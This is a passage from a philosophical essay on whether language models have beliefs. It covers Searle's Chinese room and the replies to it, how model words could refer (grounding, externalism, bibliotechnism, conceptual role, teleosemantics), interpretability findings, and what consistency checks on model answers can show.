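Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He thinks all intentionality is derived, including ours, because crediting anyone with beliefs is a way of predicting what they will do. If so, a model's intentionality is not inferior to ours because it is derived. Other philosophers accept that some intentionality is original but think a machine could have that kind too. A photograph of Alan Turing is a picture of Turing even if everyone who sees it takes it for someone else, because Turing was the man in front of the camera. Perhaps causal connections can also determine what a state in a computer is about. Fred Dretske thought the state would also need the right history, which rules out pocket calculators but might not rule out a system that learns.

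Searle later held that states with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. This lets him answer the photograph example, but it makes his argument depend on a link between belief and consciousness that his 1980 paper did not defend.

### Could something else in the room understand Chinese?

According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man does not. The man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rule book, the files of symbols and the scratch paper.

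Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the files, do all the working in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

But a part of someone can do things that the person can't. Jack Copeland gives the example of a cricketer catching a ball, when parts of the brain solve equations that most cricketers couldn't solve. Block and the philosopher David Cole suggest that the man who memorised the program would be like someone with two personalities, one that speaks only English and one that speaks only Chinese. The English speaker's ignorance would not be evidence about what the Chinese speaker understands.

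Searle considered a version of this idea and replied that the supposed Chinese speaker knows only that one squiggle follows another. He also accused his critics of begging the question, because he thought their only reason for believing in this second speaker was that it gives the right answers. He added that if a suitable input and output with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding something, since it also processes information at some level of description.

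The critics don't have to show that the system understands Chinese. Searle claims to have proved that no computer could understand anything just by running a program, so he has to rule out understanding anywhere in the system. The man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese doesn't rule that out, even after he has memorised the rules.

According to the virtual mind reply, running the program might create a new mind that understands Chinese. This mind would be distinct from both the man and the whole system, much as a video game character is neither the console nor the software. Cole defends the idea by pointing out that a real conversation, unlike Schank's stories about strangers in restaurants, would include questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not describe Searle. Cole then supposes that the same program also answers questions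 in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and that the Korean speaker denies knowing any Chinese. There would seem to be two speakers with incompatible beliefs, so they couldn't both be identical with the one system that produces them.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person carrying out instructions could produce a disembodied understanding without any effect on their own consciousness. Cole's argument shows only that if running the program produces understanding, someone other than the man understands. The idea of a separate mind like this was fanciful in 1980, but a chat model can already produce several personas.

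### Robots, brains and magnets

Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They propose putting it in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle points out that they have then given up the claim that thinking is only manipulating symbols. He also thinks the robot still wouldn't understand anything. Suppose the man is inside it, and some of the symbols he receives come from the camera while some of those he sends out move the legs. He doesn't know this, and to him they are just more symbols. Searle could say the same about current models that accept photographs, since the photographs reach the network as numbers.

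Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown only that a man with a rule book is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, which doesn't mean that every link would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind of link was.

In the brain simulator reply, the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she understands a story. Supporters of the reply argue that if she understands the story, the program must too. Searle responds by replacing the neurons with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and having the man open and close the valves according to instructions. The pipes produce the right Chinese answers, but Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He argues that the program copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce intentional states. In his view,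 we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything than to expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched.

However, simulating some activities amounts to doing them. In the 1940s Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out with pencil and paper, and someone who had never heard of chess could have used it to produce real chess moves. Similarly, a machine that simulates adding up a bill gets the total. Functionalists think the same is true of belief, whereas Searle thinks belief is like rain, because simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

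The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle's position with a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace the cells in your brain with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old cells did. You would go on speaking as before, but if Searle is right, at some point you would probably stop meaning anything by what you said, and no one listening could tell when. Searle can accept this, since he never thought that behaviour guaranteed meaning, but he needs to explain what the lost cells contributed.

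In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied to Searle in *Scientific American* with the "luminous room". Someone who doubts that light consists of electromagnetic waves takes a magnet into a dark room and shakes it. This produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so he concludes that the theory is false. The waves' frequency is far too low for the eye to see them. The Churchlands thought Searle was making a similar mistake about symbols. They agreed that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, because they thought it used the wrong kind of computation. But they did not think anyone could rule out every kind of computation by imagining himself in the room.

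The comparison weakens Searle's appeal to what seems obvious, but it gives no positive reason to think that computation can produce meaning. Physicists have a well-tested theory of why fast waves are visible and slow ones aren't, but nobody has a comparable theory of which computations produce understanding.

### Is the story misleading?

Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story that works by prompting a gut reaction, which he thinks is unreliable. One of his objections is that readers picture a man shuffling some papers, when a program capable of real conversation would need vastly more work than that. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly two steps of arithmetic per weight to produce one token, such as the word "yes", so a man doing one step a second would take more than 6,000 years to produce it. Dennett argues that a system that slow could not count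 as intelligent, because intelligence requires keeping up with a changing environment.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, another critic of Searle, doesn't think speed matters to understanding. He argues that if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Maudlin seems right that slowness doesn't rule out understanding. But Dennett still has a point about the limits of imagination, since few people can reliably judge what billions of steps could produce.

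It is also easy to invent thought experiments that prompt the opposite intuition. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and aware of its own activity. The neurons would wrongly find it absurd that exchanging chemicals could add up to someone who understands English. Searle can reply that he is inside the room, not imagining an unfamiliar system from outside, and that he knows the difference between reading English and copying squiggles. This is good evidence about him, but the systems reply shows why it is weaker evidence about anything else the program might produce.

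### How philosophers vote

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked a hundred questions of philosophers, mostly academics in English-speaking countries and others who publish in English. One was "Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 67 percent accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 18 percent favoured "understands", and 15 percent gave another answer. These figures are based on 1,031 people and exclude 122 who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists it as one of sixty additional questions. The organisers put each of these to a sixth of the participants and made it optional for the rest, so many of those who answered the Chinese room question had chosen to.

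This result supports Searle less than it appears to, because the question was about the room rather than his argument, and many of his critics would give the same answer he does. The Churchlands agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese but still thought the argument was bad. The wording also doesn't specify whether the question is about the man, the program or the whole system.

Responses to another question in the survey suggest that many philosophers don't accept his wider conclusion. When asked which groups have some conscious members, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, and 27 percent rejected or leaned against including them. The two results are compatible, because consciousness differs from understanding and future AI systems need not be ordinary computers. The survey took place two years before ChatGPT came out, so few respondents can have had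 a system like that in mind.

### What behaviour can show

According to the other minds reply, we know that other people understand Chinese only from how they behave, so if a computer behaves the same way, we should say that it understands Chinese too. Searle answers that he was asking what understanding is, not how we can tell who has it. He argues that understanding can't just be computation and the right output, since he could have both in the room without understanding Chinese.

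Searle accepts behaviour as some evidence of intentionality. If a robot with a simulated brain behaved just like a human being, he agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with intentionality if we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would change our minds once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. He says we credit dogs and apes with intentionality both because it helps us make sense of their behaviour and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us.

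Someone can reject Searle's argument and still think that behaving intelligently isn't enough for understanding. Block, for example, was one of the first to press the systems reply, and his lookup-table machine is the most famous case against purely behavioural tests. A typed conversation that lasts at most an hour can go only finitely many ways. Block imagines programmers who write out every sensible conversation in advance and store them all in a machine. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and prints the next line.

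Nobody could build this machine, because the table would be impossibly large, but it would pass any test of that length. It would affirm that Paris is the capital of France, deny that this is false and send a traveller to the right city. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, since its programmers had done all the thinking. He objects to how this particular machine produces its answers, so he can allow that a machine with a different program might understand, whereas Searle's objection applies to every program. The philosopher Georges Rey likewise defends the view that thinking is a kind of computation but denies that passing a conversational test is enough to show that a machine is thinking.

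So behaviour can't prove that a system has beliefs, but it could still be evidence. Let B be the hypothesis that a system has a certain belief, and let E be the behaviour we observe. By Bayes' rule,

P(B | E) / P(not-B | E) = [P(B) / P(not-B)] × [P(E | B) / P(E | not-B)].

Observing a behaviour should multiply the odds that a system has a belief by how many times more likely the behaviour is with the belief than without it. Someone who starts with even odds, and thinks the behaviour is four times more likely from a believer, should end up with a credence of 0.8. The Chinese room and Block's machine both suggest that the probability of the behaviour without the belief is above zero. The behaviour would be no evidence at all only if it were just as likely without the belief as with it.

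Searle has a reason to think that behaviour is no evidence of belief, at least in a computer. The program determines the computer's answers, so they will be the same whether or not it has beliefs. But this reasoning also assumes that no program makes any difference to whether a computer has beliefs, and Searle's numbered argument concludes only that a program is not enough. If some programs contribute to having beliefs and others, such as Block's table, do not, then behaviour can help us find out which kind a machine is running. We need that help with a language model because nobody can simply read off from its billions of weights how it arrives at its answers.

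### Learned weights and the missing ingredient

Some people think Searle's argument no longer applies, because a language model learns its weights instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, for example, argues that the way language models achieve their fluency "fatally undermines" Searle's argument, but allows that his conclusion might still be true.

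The numbered argument still applies to a model with learned weights. After training, the model produces each token by multiplying and adding numbers, and a man with the weights on paper and enough time could do this without knowing what any of the tokens mean. Searle said that nothing in his case depended on the details of Schank's program. The philosopher Peter Winch anticipated the statistical version of the argument in 1958, when he wrote that understanding Chinese is not the same as having a firm grasp of how probable the various Chinese words are.

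Learning matters more to Searle's claim that a computer's apparent intentionality exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. That was plausible for Schank's program, because people had written its restaurant script. But nobody wrote the Othello network's representation of the board, and that representation guided the network's moves before any researcher interpreted it. Searle could reply that the network would have done the same calculations whatever the numbers stood for. That is fair, but it relies on the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics, which his critics dispute.

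*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* reaches a conclusion close to Searle's by a different argument. It claims that a model's words lack meaning because models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions, although people can still learn true things from the words. This won't persuade anyone who is undecided about whether models have beliefs, since it is just as uncertain whether they have intentions.

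Asking a model whether it understands doesn't help either, because the man in the room could answer yes or no in Chinese without knowing which answer he had given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 conversation in which ChatGPT wrote that it understood English words and later, when asked about Searle, agreed that it "doesn't truly understand meaning in the human sense".

If Searle's argument succeeds, it shows that running a program isn't enough to give a language model beliefs, but it leaves open whether the model has them for some other reason. Searle said that our brains are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He thought that whether something made of different materials could have those powers was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll.

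To conclude that today's models have no beliefs, Searle needs the further claim that computers lack whatever else belief requires. He thought they did, because he took intentionality to be a biological phenomenon that depends on the brain's chemistry, much as milk production depends on the body's. But he didn't say which features of that chemistry matter. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the brain's relevant powers lie in its patterns of connections, which a computer might share. If Fodor was right, the further requirement is a suitable causal connection to the world rather than a kind of hardware, and whatever connection a language model has to Paris runs mostly through the people who wrote about it.

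## How a model's words could refer to things in the world

A belief that Paris is the capital of France has to be about Paris. If a language model has this belief, something must connect the numbers inside it to a city that its training data represents mostly through text. Even if Searle's argument fails and computers can mean things, we still need to explain how a language model can mean Paris rather than Lyon or nothing at all.

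Grounding is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, with an example that Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters, so she could go on forever without learning that one of them stands for horses.

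Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. He left aside Searle's question of whether the machine understands anything. He was more hopeful than Searle, and proposed combining symbolic programs with neural networks. A language model is a neural network, but one that has learned only from text still seems limited in the way a dictionary is. Training gives words that occur in similar contexts similar lists of numbers, so the list for "Paris" ends up close to the list for "Lyon", but this only relates words to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this new version of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem.

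### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument that text is not enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding). They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. In symbols,

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of things speakers might want to get across, and M contains each pair of an expression and something a speaker could use it to convey. To understand an expression is to get from it to what the speaker wanted to convey. A system trained only on form sees members of E and never sees members of I, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn which belong together.

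Bender and Koller's example has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails. But when a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has no idea what to say. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

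This has turned out to be a poor prediction of behaviour, because current chat models give sensible answers to questions like A's. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that they were talking about systems trained only to predict text, whereas chat models have had further training, and that the octopus had read far less than any model.

The octopus also couldn't pick out a coconut if it saw one, and more reading might not change that. It's harder to say whether this stops its word "coconut" from being about coconuts. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a capable octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. They cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden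 state, given the sequence so far. So a network can infer what produces a sequence of symbols, at least in a simple artificial setting. Goldstein and Levinstein still have no firm view on whether the octopus would represent the catapult.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

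### Borrowing reference from other speakers

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) starts from the fact that people often talk about things they have never encountered. Suppose ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

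Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained this mistake. His one substantial belief about Peano is false, and it fits Gödel better, but his message is still about Peano. Philosophers in the tradition of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, known as externalists, explain this by the history of the name. Luke got "Peano" from people who got it from other people, in a chain that goes back to Peano. Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

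If Luke needs no contact with Peano, it is unclear why a model should. Its training text consists of words that people used to talk about Peano and Paris, and those words have histories whether or not the model can trace them. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the important question is whether a model belongs to the community of speakers that uses the word. They don't claim to settle this, but they think the ordinary way chat models converse is evidence that they do belong. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only by text on a screen. If he wrote "Get me out of here!", most of us would accept him as a fellow speaker. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks reference requires having seen things, but we may accept Izzy partly because he is a person.

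The main objection is that reference requires intentions, and a model may not intend anything. Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very sophisticated, since small children refer to things without any thoughts about speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have even an implicit intention of this kind. Millière and Buckner report two proposals that don't require the model to have one. Koch proposes that a model's design can take the place of the intention, since developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use, and Pepp proposes that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a name on. On either proposal, the model's "Paris" would refer to Paris. But if reference requires less, then showing that a model's words refer tells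 us less about whether it has beliefs.

### Libraries and librarians

Words can refer to something even if whatever produced them has no beliefs about it. Suppose a page from a biography falls into a faulty photocopier, which copies the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The copy is about Shakespeare, even though nobody meant to make it and the photocopier believes nothing about him. So showing that the words in a model's output refer to things would not show that the model itself refers to anything by them.

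Lederman and Mahowald (2024) build on this example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* The biographer's own words have what they call basic meaning, which only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The copy has derivative meaning, which it inherits from the original. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, as technologies for passing on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. If bibliotechnism is right, a model's sentences about Paris do refer to the city, but they inherit their meaning from people's writing, and the model itself means nothing by them.

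An obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer it with the example of a simple program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name from its data. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it is still meaningful because its words come from meaningful text and the program preserves the sentence's structure. A program that draws single words at random might also print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but only by a fluke, and Lederman and Mahowald think that this string would not be a meaningful sentence. They think language models are more like the name-swapping program, because a model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if it were trained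 on gibberish.

It is harder to explain how a model could refer to something with a new name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre. But presumably nobody in the training data called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference. In a second task, a model would draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald ask what would follow if models succeeded at these tasks, but did not test how reliably they do.

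A bibliotechnist could attribute the missing intention to people around the model. The makers of a thermometer intend its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of, and perhaps the makers of a model have a similarly general intention. Or perhaps the user intends "Marion Starlight" to name whoever fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald object that the name would still seem to refer if a random process had produced the prompt. They take most seriously the idea that readers supply the meaning, but readers can also make sense of words formed by wind blowing over sand.

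A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how it will answer further questions about her. For an interpretationist, a good explanation of this kind is direct evidence that the model has intentions and beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald therefore argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become somewhat more confident that models have them. The Robespierre case seems weaker than the picture case, though, because the new name could get its reference from the words around it. "Committee of Public Safety" already refers in the ordinary inherited way, and the description as a whole fits one man.

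### Meaning as a place in a web of concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that meaning has to start from reference. "Perpetual motion machine" means something, although no such machine can exist. Words for ordinary objects, such as "postage stamp", are also a problem for the assumption. A country could issue stamps made of glass or stamps larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, but we recognise them as stamps because we know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that it gets delivered.

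On this view, the meaning of a concept lies largely in its conceptual role, which is the way it relates to other concepts. In physics, the equation

f = m × a

relates force, mass and acceleration. Most people who use it can't say what forces or masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about them are not meaningless. A model whose internal states for stamps, letters and payment are related in the right way would likewise have part of the meaning of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach these relations because people's concepts produced the text, just as the moon's path can teach us about gravity because gravity produced the path. They say that the octopus is missing part of what "coconut" means, such as what coconuts look like, but has other parts.

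Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Musker and Pavlick (2023) that compared GPT-4 with people on this sort of conceptual knowledge. The experiment used stories about objects, such as a bundle of cloth that someone had tied to a stick to wipe up a spill. The researchers varied why the object was made, its physical structure, what its user wanted and what the user did with it. GPT-4's judgements about whether to call the object a mop were very similar to people's. The object's physical structure and use mattered more than the purpose behind it.

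But a word's role alone doesn't seem to settle what it refers to. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from sentences containing "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference is one part of a word's role and say that it matters for some words and not others. It matters for "Paris", because whether the belief that Paris is the capital of France is true depends on facts about that particular city. A word's history could help settle what it refers to when its role doesn't, so the two theories may work better together.

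Millière and Buckner raise two further problems. If a concept's meaning depends on the whole web, any change in the web could change every meaning in it. The statistical relations a model learns also may not be the ones that matter for meaning, since inferring that a stamped letter will be delivered takes more than predicting that "delivered" is likely to follow "stamped letter".

### What training selects for

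According to teleological theories, what a state represents depends on its function, which comes from the process that selected the state. For example, toads have internal states that respond to small, dark, moving things. These states persisted because toads that had them caught more flies.

A belief has to be able to be wrong, and a state's function helps explain how it can be. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog, but bees sometimes trigger it too. If the state represented whatever triggers it, it would mean "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But if its function is to detect flies, it is wrong when a bee triggers it.

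Training also selects internal states, but a base model's training rewards only the prediction of words, so a state connected with "Paris" might only have the function of tracking how people write about Paris. Coelho Mollo and Millière think later training can give such a state a function that concerns the city itself. When people rate a model's answers, they favour accurate ones, so training keeps internal states partly because they help the answers fit the world. A state that led the model to wrongly answer "Lyon" would then be failing to perform its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that such states can be about the world, not that models understand anything, have mental states or have any conception of truth.

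Lederman and Mahowald object that base models already produce text that seems just as meaningful, so it would be odd if reference began only with the ratings. Another problem is that raters can only favour answers that seem accurate to them, and they also like answers that agree with them. The states that survive training might therefore have the function of tracking what raters approve of, which differs from the truth wherever the raters are wrong. This is less of a problem when developers score a model by an automatic check, such as whether the code it writes passes a set of tests.

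### Maps inside the network

Experiments matter to all these theories because they can test what a model's internal states respond to and how the model uses them. The Othello network of 2023 is still the clearest case of an internal model of a small world. But researchers later found thousands of narrow rules in the network, and Millière and Buckner point out that nobody has shown that it uses its internal board to play out future moves. Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested models on Othello, logic puzzles and navigation, and found that they could do well on existing tests even though their internal picture of the game or the city was not fully coherent. Othello is also a poor guide to reference, because the moves and the rules together determine the whole board, so the network never had to connect its symbols to anything outside the game.

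Gurnee and Tegmark found a map of places in the activations of Llama-2, which had learned from text alone. This map is more relevant to reference because places such as Paris exist outside the text. The activations also encoded the dates of events, and both results held up when the researchers reworded the prompts. According to Millière and Buckner, it is more controversial whether language models rely on such maps in the way the Othello network relied on its representation of the board.

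Two studies from 2025, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, traced the steps between question and answer in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A given concept activated the same internal features in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific parts of the network handled only the final translation. The model also answered some factual questions by combining facts stored separately. These results are evidence against the idea that the model only matches familiar wordings. They are what one would expect if it had something like a single concept behind the different words for a thing, but they don't show what connects that concept to the thing.

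Connecting a few of a model's words to things in the world might be enough for it to connect related words too. Patel and Pavlick, who ran the experiment in which GPT-3 matched colours to their codes, found something similar with directions. They showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, along with examples that gave the direction of the 1. After examples that involved only north and east, GPT-3 could also answer questions about south and west. It could still do the task when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual directions no longer applied, which makes it unlikely that it was repeating something from its training data.

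### Adding images and tools

A model that accepts photographs can pick out a coconut, which the octopus couldn't do. Developers can train such a model on pairs of images and captions, so that it represents a picture of a cat and the word "cat" with similar lists of numbers. Searle's answer to the robot reply would still apply to this model, but the objection that models have only had text as input would not. Goldstein and Levinstein think a sceptic who relies on that objection can win at most a Pyrrhic victory.

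Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They don't seem necessary if Luke can refer to Peano without having seen him. The case against sufficiency is that a network trained to guess whether a caption belongs to an image is rewarded for matching the two, which is different from being right about the world. Piantadosi and Hill think images enrich a model's concepts, as the discovery that water is H₂O added to a concept that already meant something. They also report that models trained on images as well as text match human judgements better. On the causal theory, a photograph of Paris also gives the model a link to the city that doesn't depend on anyone's description of it.

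Tools connect a model to particular things as they are now. If an agent checks an online thermometer in Paris, the number it receives depends on the weather there, not on what people once wrote about the city. An agent can also create a file, name it and open it again later, which looks like a practical version of Lederman and Mahowald's picture task. The file and its name are both new, and the computer returns an error if the agent gets the name wrong. A bibliotechnist can still point out that the computer's filing system links the name to the file, no matter who types it. Opening the right file therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent meant anything by the name.

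## What passing a consistency check shows

A consistency check tests whether a system's answers fit together, and the tester doesn't need to know which answers are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that we can still check claims about it for consistency, because it must be one or the other. The "yes" and "no" about Paris pass a simple check of this kind, and they would still pass if the capital of France were Lyon.

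### Four checks

Write A(P) = 1 if a system affirms the sentence P, and A(P) = 0 if it doesn't. Write ¬P for the negation of P. If P is "Paris is the capital of France", ¬P is "Paris is not the capital of France". A system passes the negation check if it doesn't affirm both:

A(P) + A(¬P) ≤ 1.

The paraphrase check compares two sentences, P and P′, that express the same proposition, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". The system should affirm both or neither:

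A(P) = A(P′).

The implication check applies when P can't be true unless Q is true as well. If Ana is in Paris, she is in France, so a system that affirms the first should also affirm the second:

A(P) ≤ A(Q).

The probability check is for credences. If c(P) is the system's credence in P, then

c(P) + c(¬P) = 1,

c(P and Q) ≤ c(P) and c(P and Q) ≤ c(Q).

Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow should have a credence of 0.3 that it won't. Her credence that it will be both rainy and windy can't be above 0.7, because every rainy and windy day is a rainy day.

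The usual argument for these rules is about bets. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. He should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so he loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of credences obeys the rules of probability exactly when no combination of bets guarantees a loss like this. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies his theorem to the probabilities that language models state. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses the size of the guaranteed loss to score how inconsistent a model's forecasts are.

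To run the probability check on a model, we need a number to treat as its credence. One option is to ask the model for a probability. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose calculating one from the probabilities of its possible answers to "Is it the case that P?" Add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "indeed", and call the total *a*. Do the same for all the ways of disagreeing, and call that total *d*. The credence is then

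c(P) = a / (a + d).

If the model agrees with P with probability a = 0.72, disagrees with probability d = 0.18 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence in P is a / (a + d) = 0.8. This measure doesn't depend on whether the model says "yes" or "indeed", but it leaves open whether the probability of an answer measures belief at all. A tester also has to ask about ¬P in a separate question. If she took d / (a + d) as the model's credence in ¬P, the two credences would add up to 1 for every model, so every model would pass the check.

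### Passing without believing

A system that never asserts anything never contradicts itself. Its A(P) is always 0, so it passes the negation, paraphrase and implication checks. Requiring an answer to every question doesn't help much. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50 percent passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It also passes the other two checks above, since 0.5 is never greater than 0.5. It fails only when the questions are more demanding. If three candidates are standing in an election, for example, it gives each a 50 percent chance of winning, which adds up to 150 percent.

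A database can pass a consistency check while giving definite answers. Suppose one stores a capital for each country and rejects any second entry. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, it will answer yes, and it will answer no for Lyon. It is consistent because a programmer wrote that rule, and few people would say that it believes anything about France. Block's table of stored conversations would likewise pass because the people who wrote them were consistent.

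A system can also pass some of the checks while being wrong about everything. A system that affirms every false sentence and denies every true one passes the negation check, because exactly one of P and ¬P is false. It also passes the paraphrase check, because two sentences that express the same proposition are true or false together. It fails the implication check, because it affirms that Paris is in Germany but denies that Paris is in Europe, although the first implies the second. But a system that describes a consistent fiction, in which Lyon is the capital of France and everything else fits with that, passes every check, because the rules of logic and probability hold in the fiction too.

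Herrmann and Levinstein make a related point about methods that search for beliefs inside a network by looking for consistency. They list other properties of sentences that behave like truth, including being true in some other possible world and being believed by most Westerners. Suppose a model tracks what most people say. If each person is consistent, majorities can't affirm both P and ¬P, and everyone who affirms P will also affirm what it implies. So the model passes the consistency check even when most people are wrong.

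The majority's views can still conflict when combined. Say one guidebook calls a café cheap and good, a second calls it cheap but not good, and a third calls it good but not cheap. Two of the three call it cheap and two call it good, but only one calls it both. A system that follows the majority will affirm that the café is cheap and that it is good, but deny that it is both. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* describes experiments suggesting that language models become inconsistent in this way, by absorbing the views of many authors who disagree.

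If the system instead reports the share of guidebooks that make each claim, the conflict disappears. It gives "cheap" two thirds, "good" two thirds and "cheap and good" one third. These probabilities are consistent, and they are the credences someone should have about what a randomly chosen guidebook will say. So a system could pass any probability check and still only be reporting how common each opinion is.

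A model's answers may conflict even if it passes many consistency checks, because most checks compare only two or three answers at a time. Suppose a model affirms three claims: exactly one of Ann and Bob is coming to dinner, exactly one of Bob and Carla is, and exactly one of Ann and Carla is. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own tests have this limit, since credences that are coherent in pairs need not come from a single coherent set of credences covering every claim.

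### Believers who fail

People fail these checks too, and in several well-known cases there is little doubt that they have beliefs. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who writes in her preface that the book surely contains some mistakes. She believes each claim in the book, since she checked them all, but she also believes that they aren't all true. These beliefs can't all be correct, yet the author seems perfectly reasonable. If the book makes 300 independent claims and her credence in each is 0.99, her credence that they are all true should be

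0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Her credences are coherent. The conflict appears only when we turn each of them into a "yes" or "no", as a tester does when recording only whether a model affirms a sentence.

Saul Kripke's 1979 case concerns paraphrase. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French, hears about a beautiful city called "Londres" and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating, and sincerely says "London is not pretty". He doesn't realise the two names belong to the same city. If a bilingual tester asked him about the city in French and then in English, he would fail the consistency check. Philosophers disagree about exactly what Pierre believes about London, but hardly anyone would conclude that he believes nothing.

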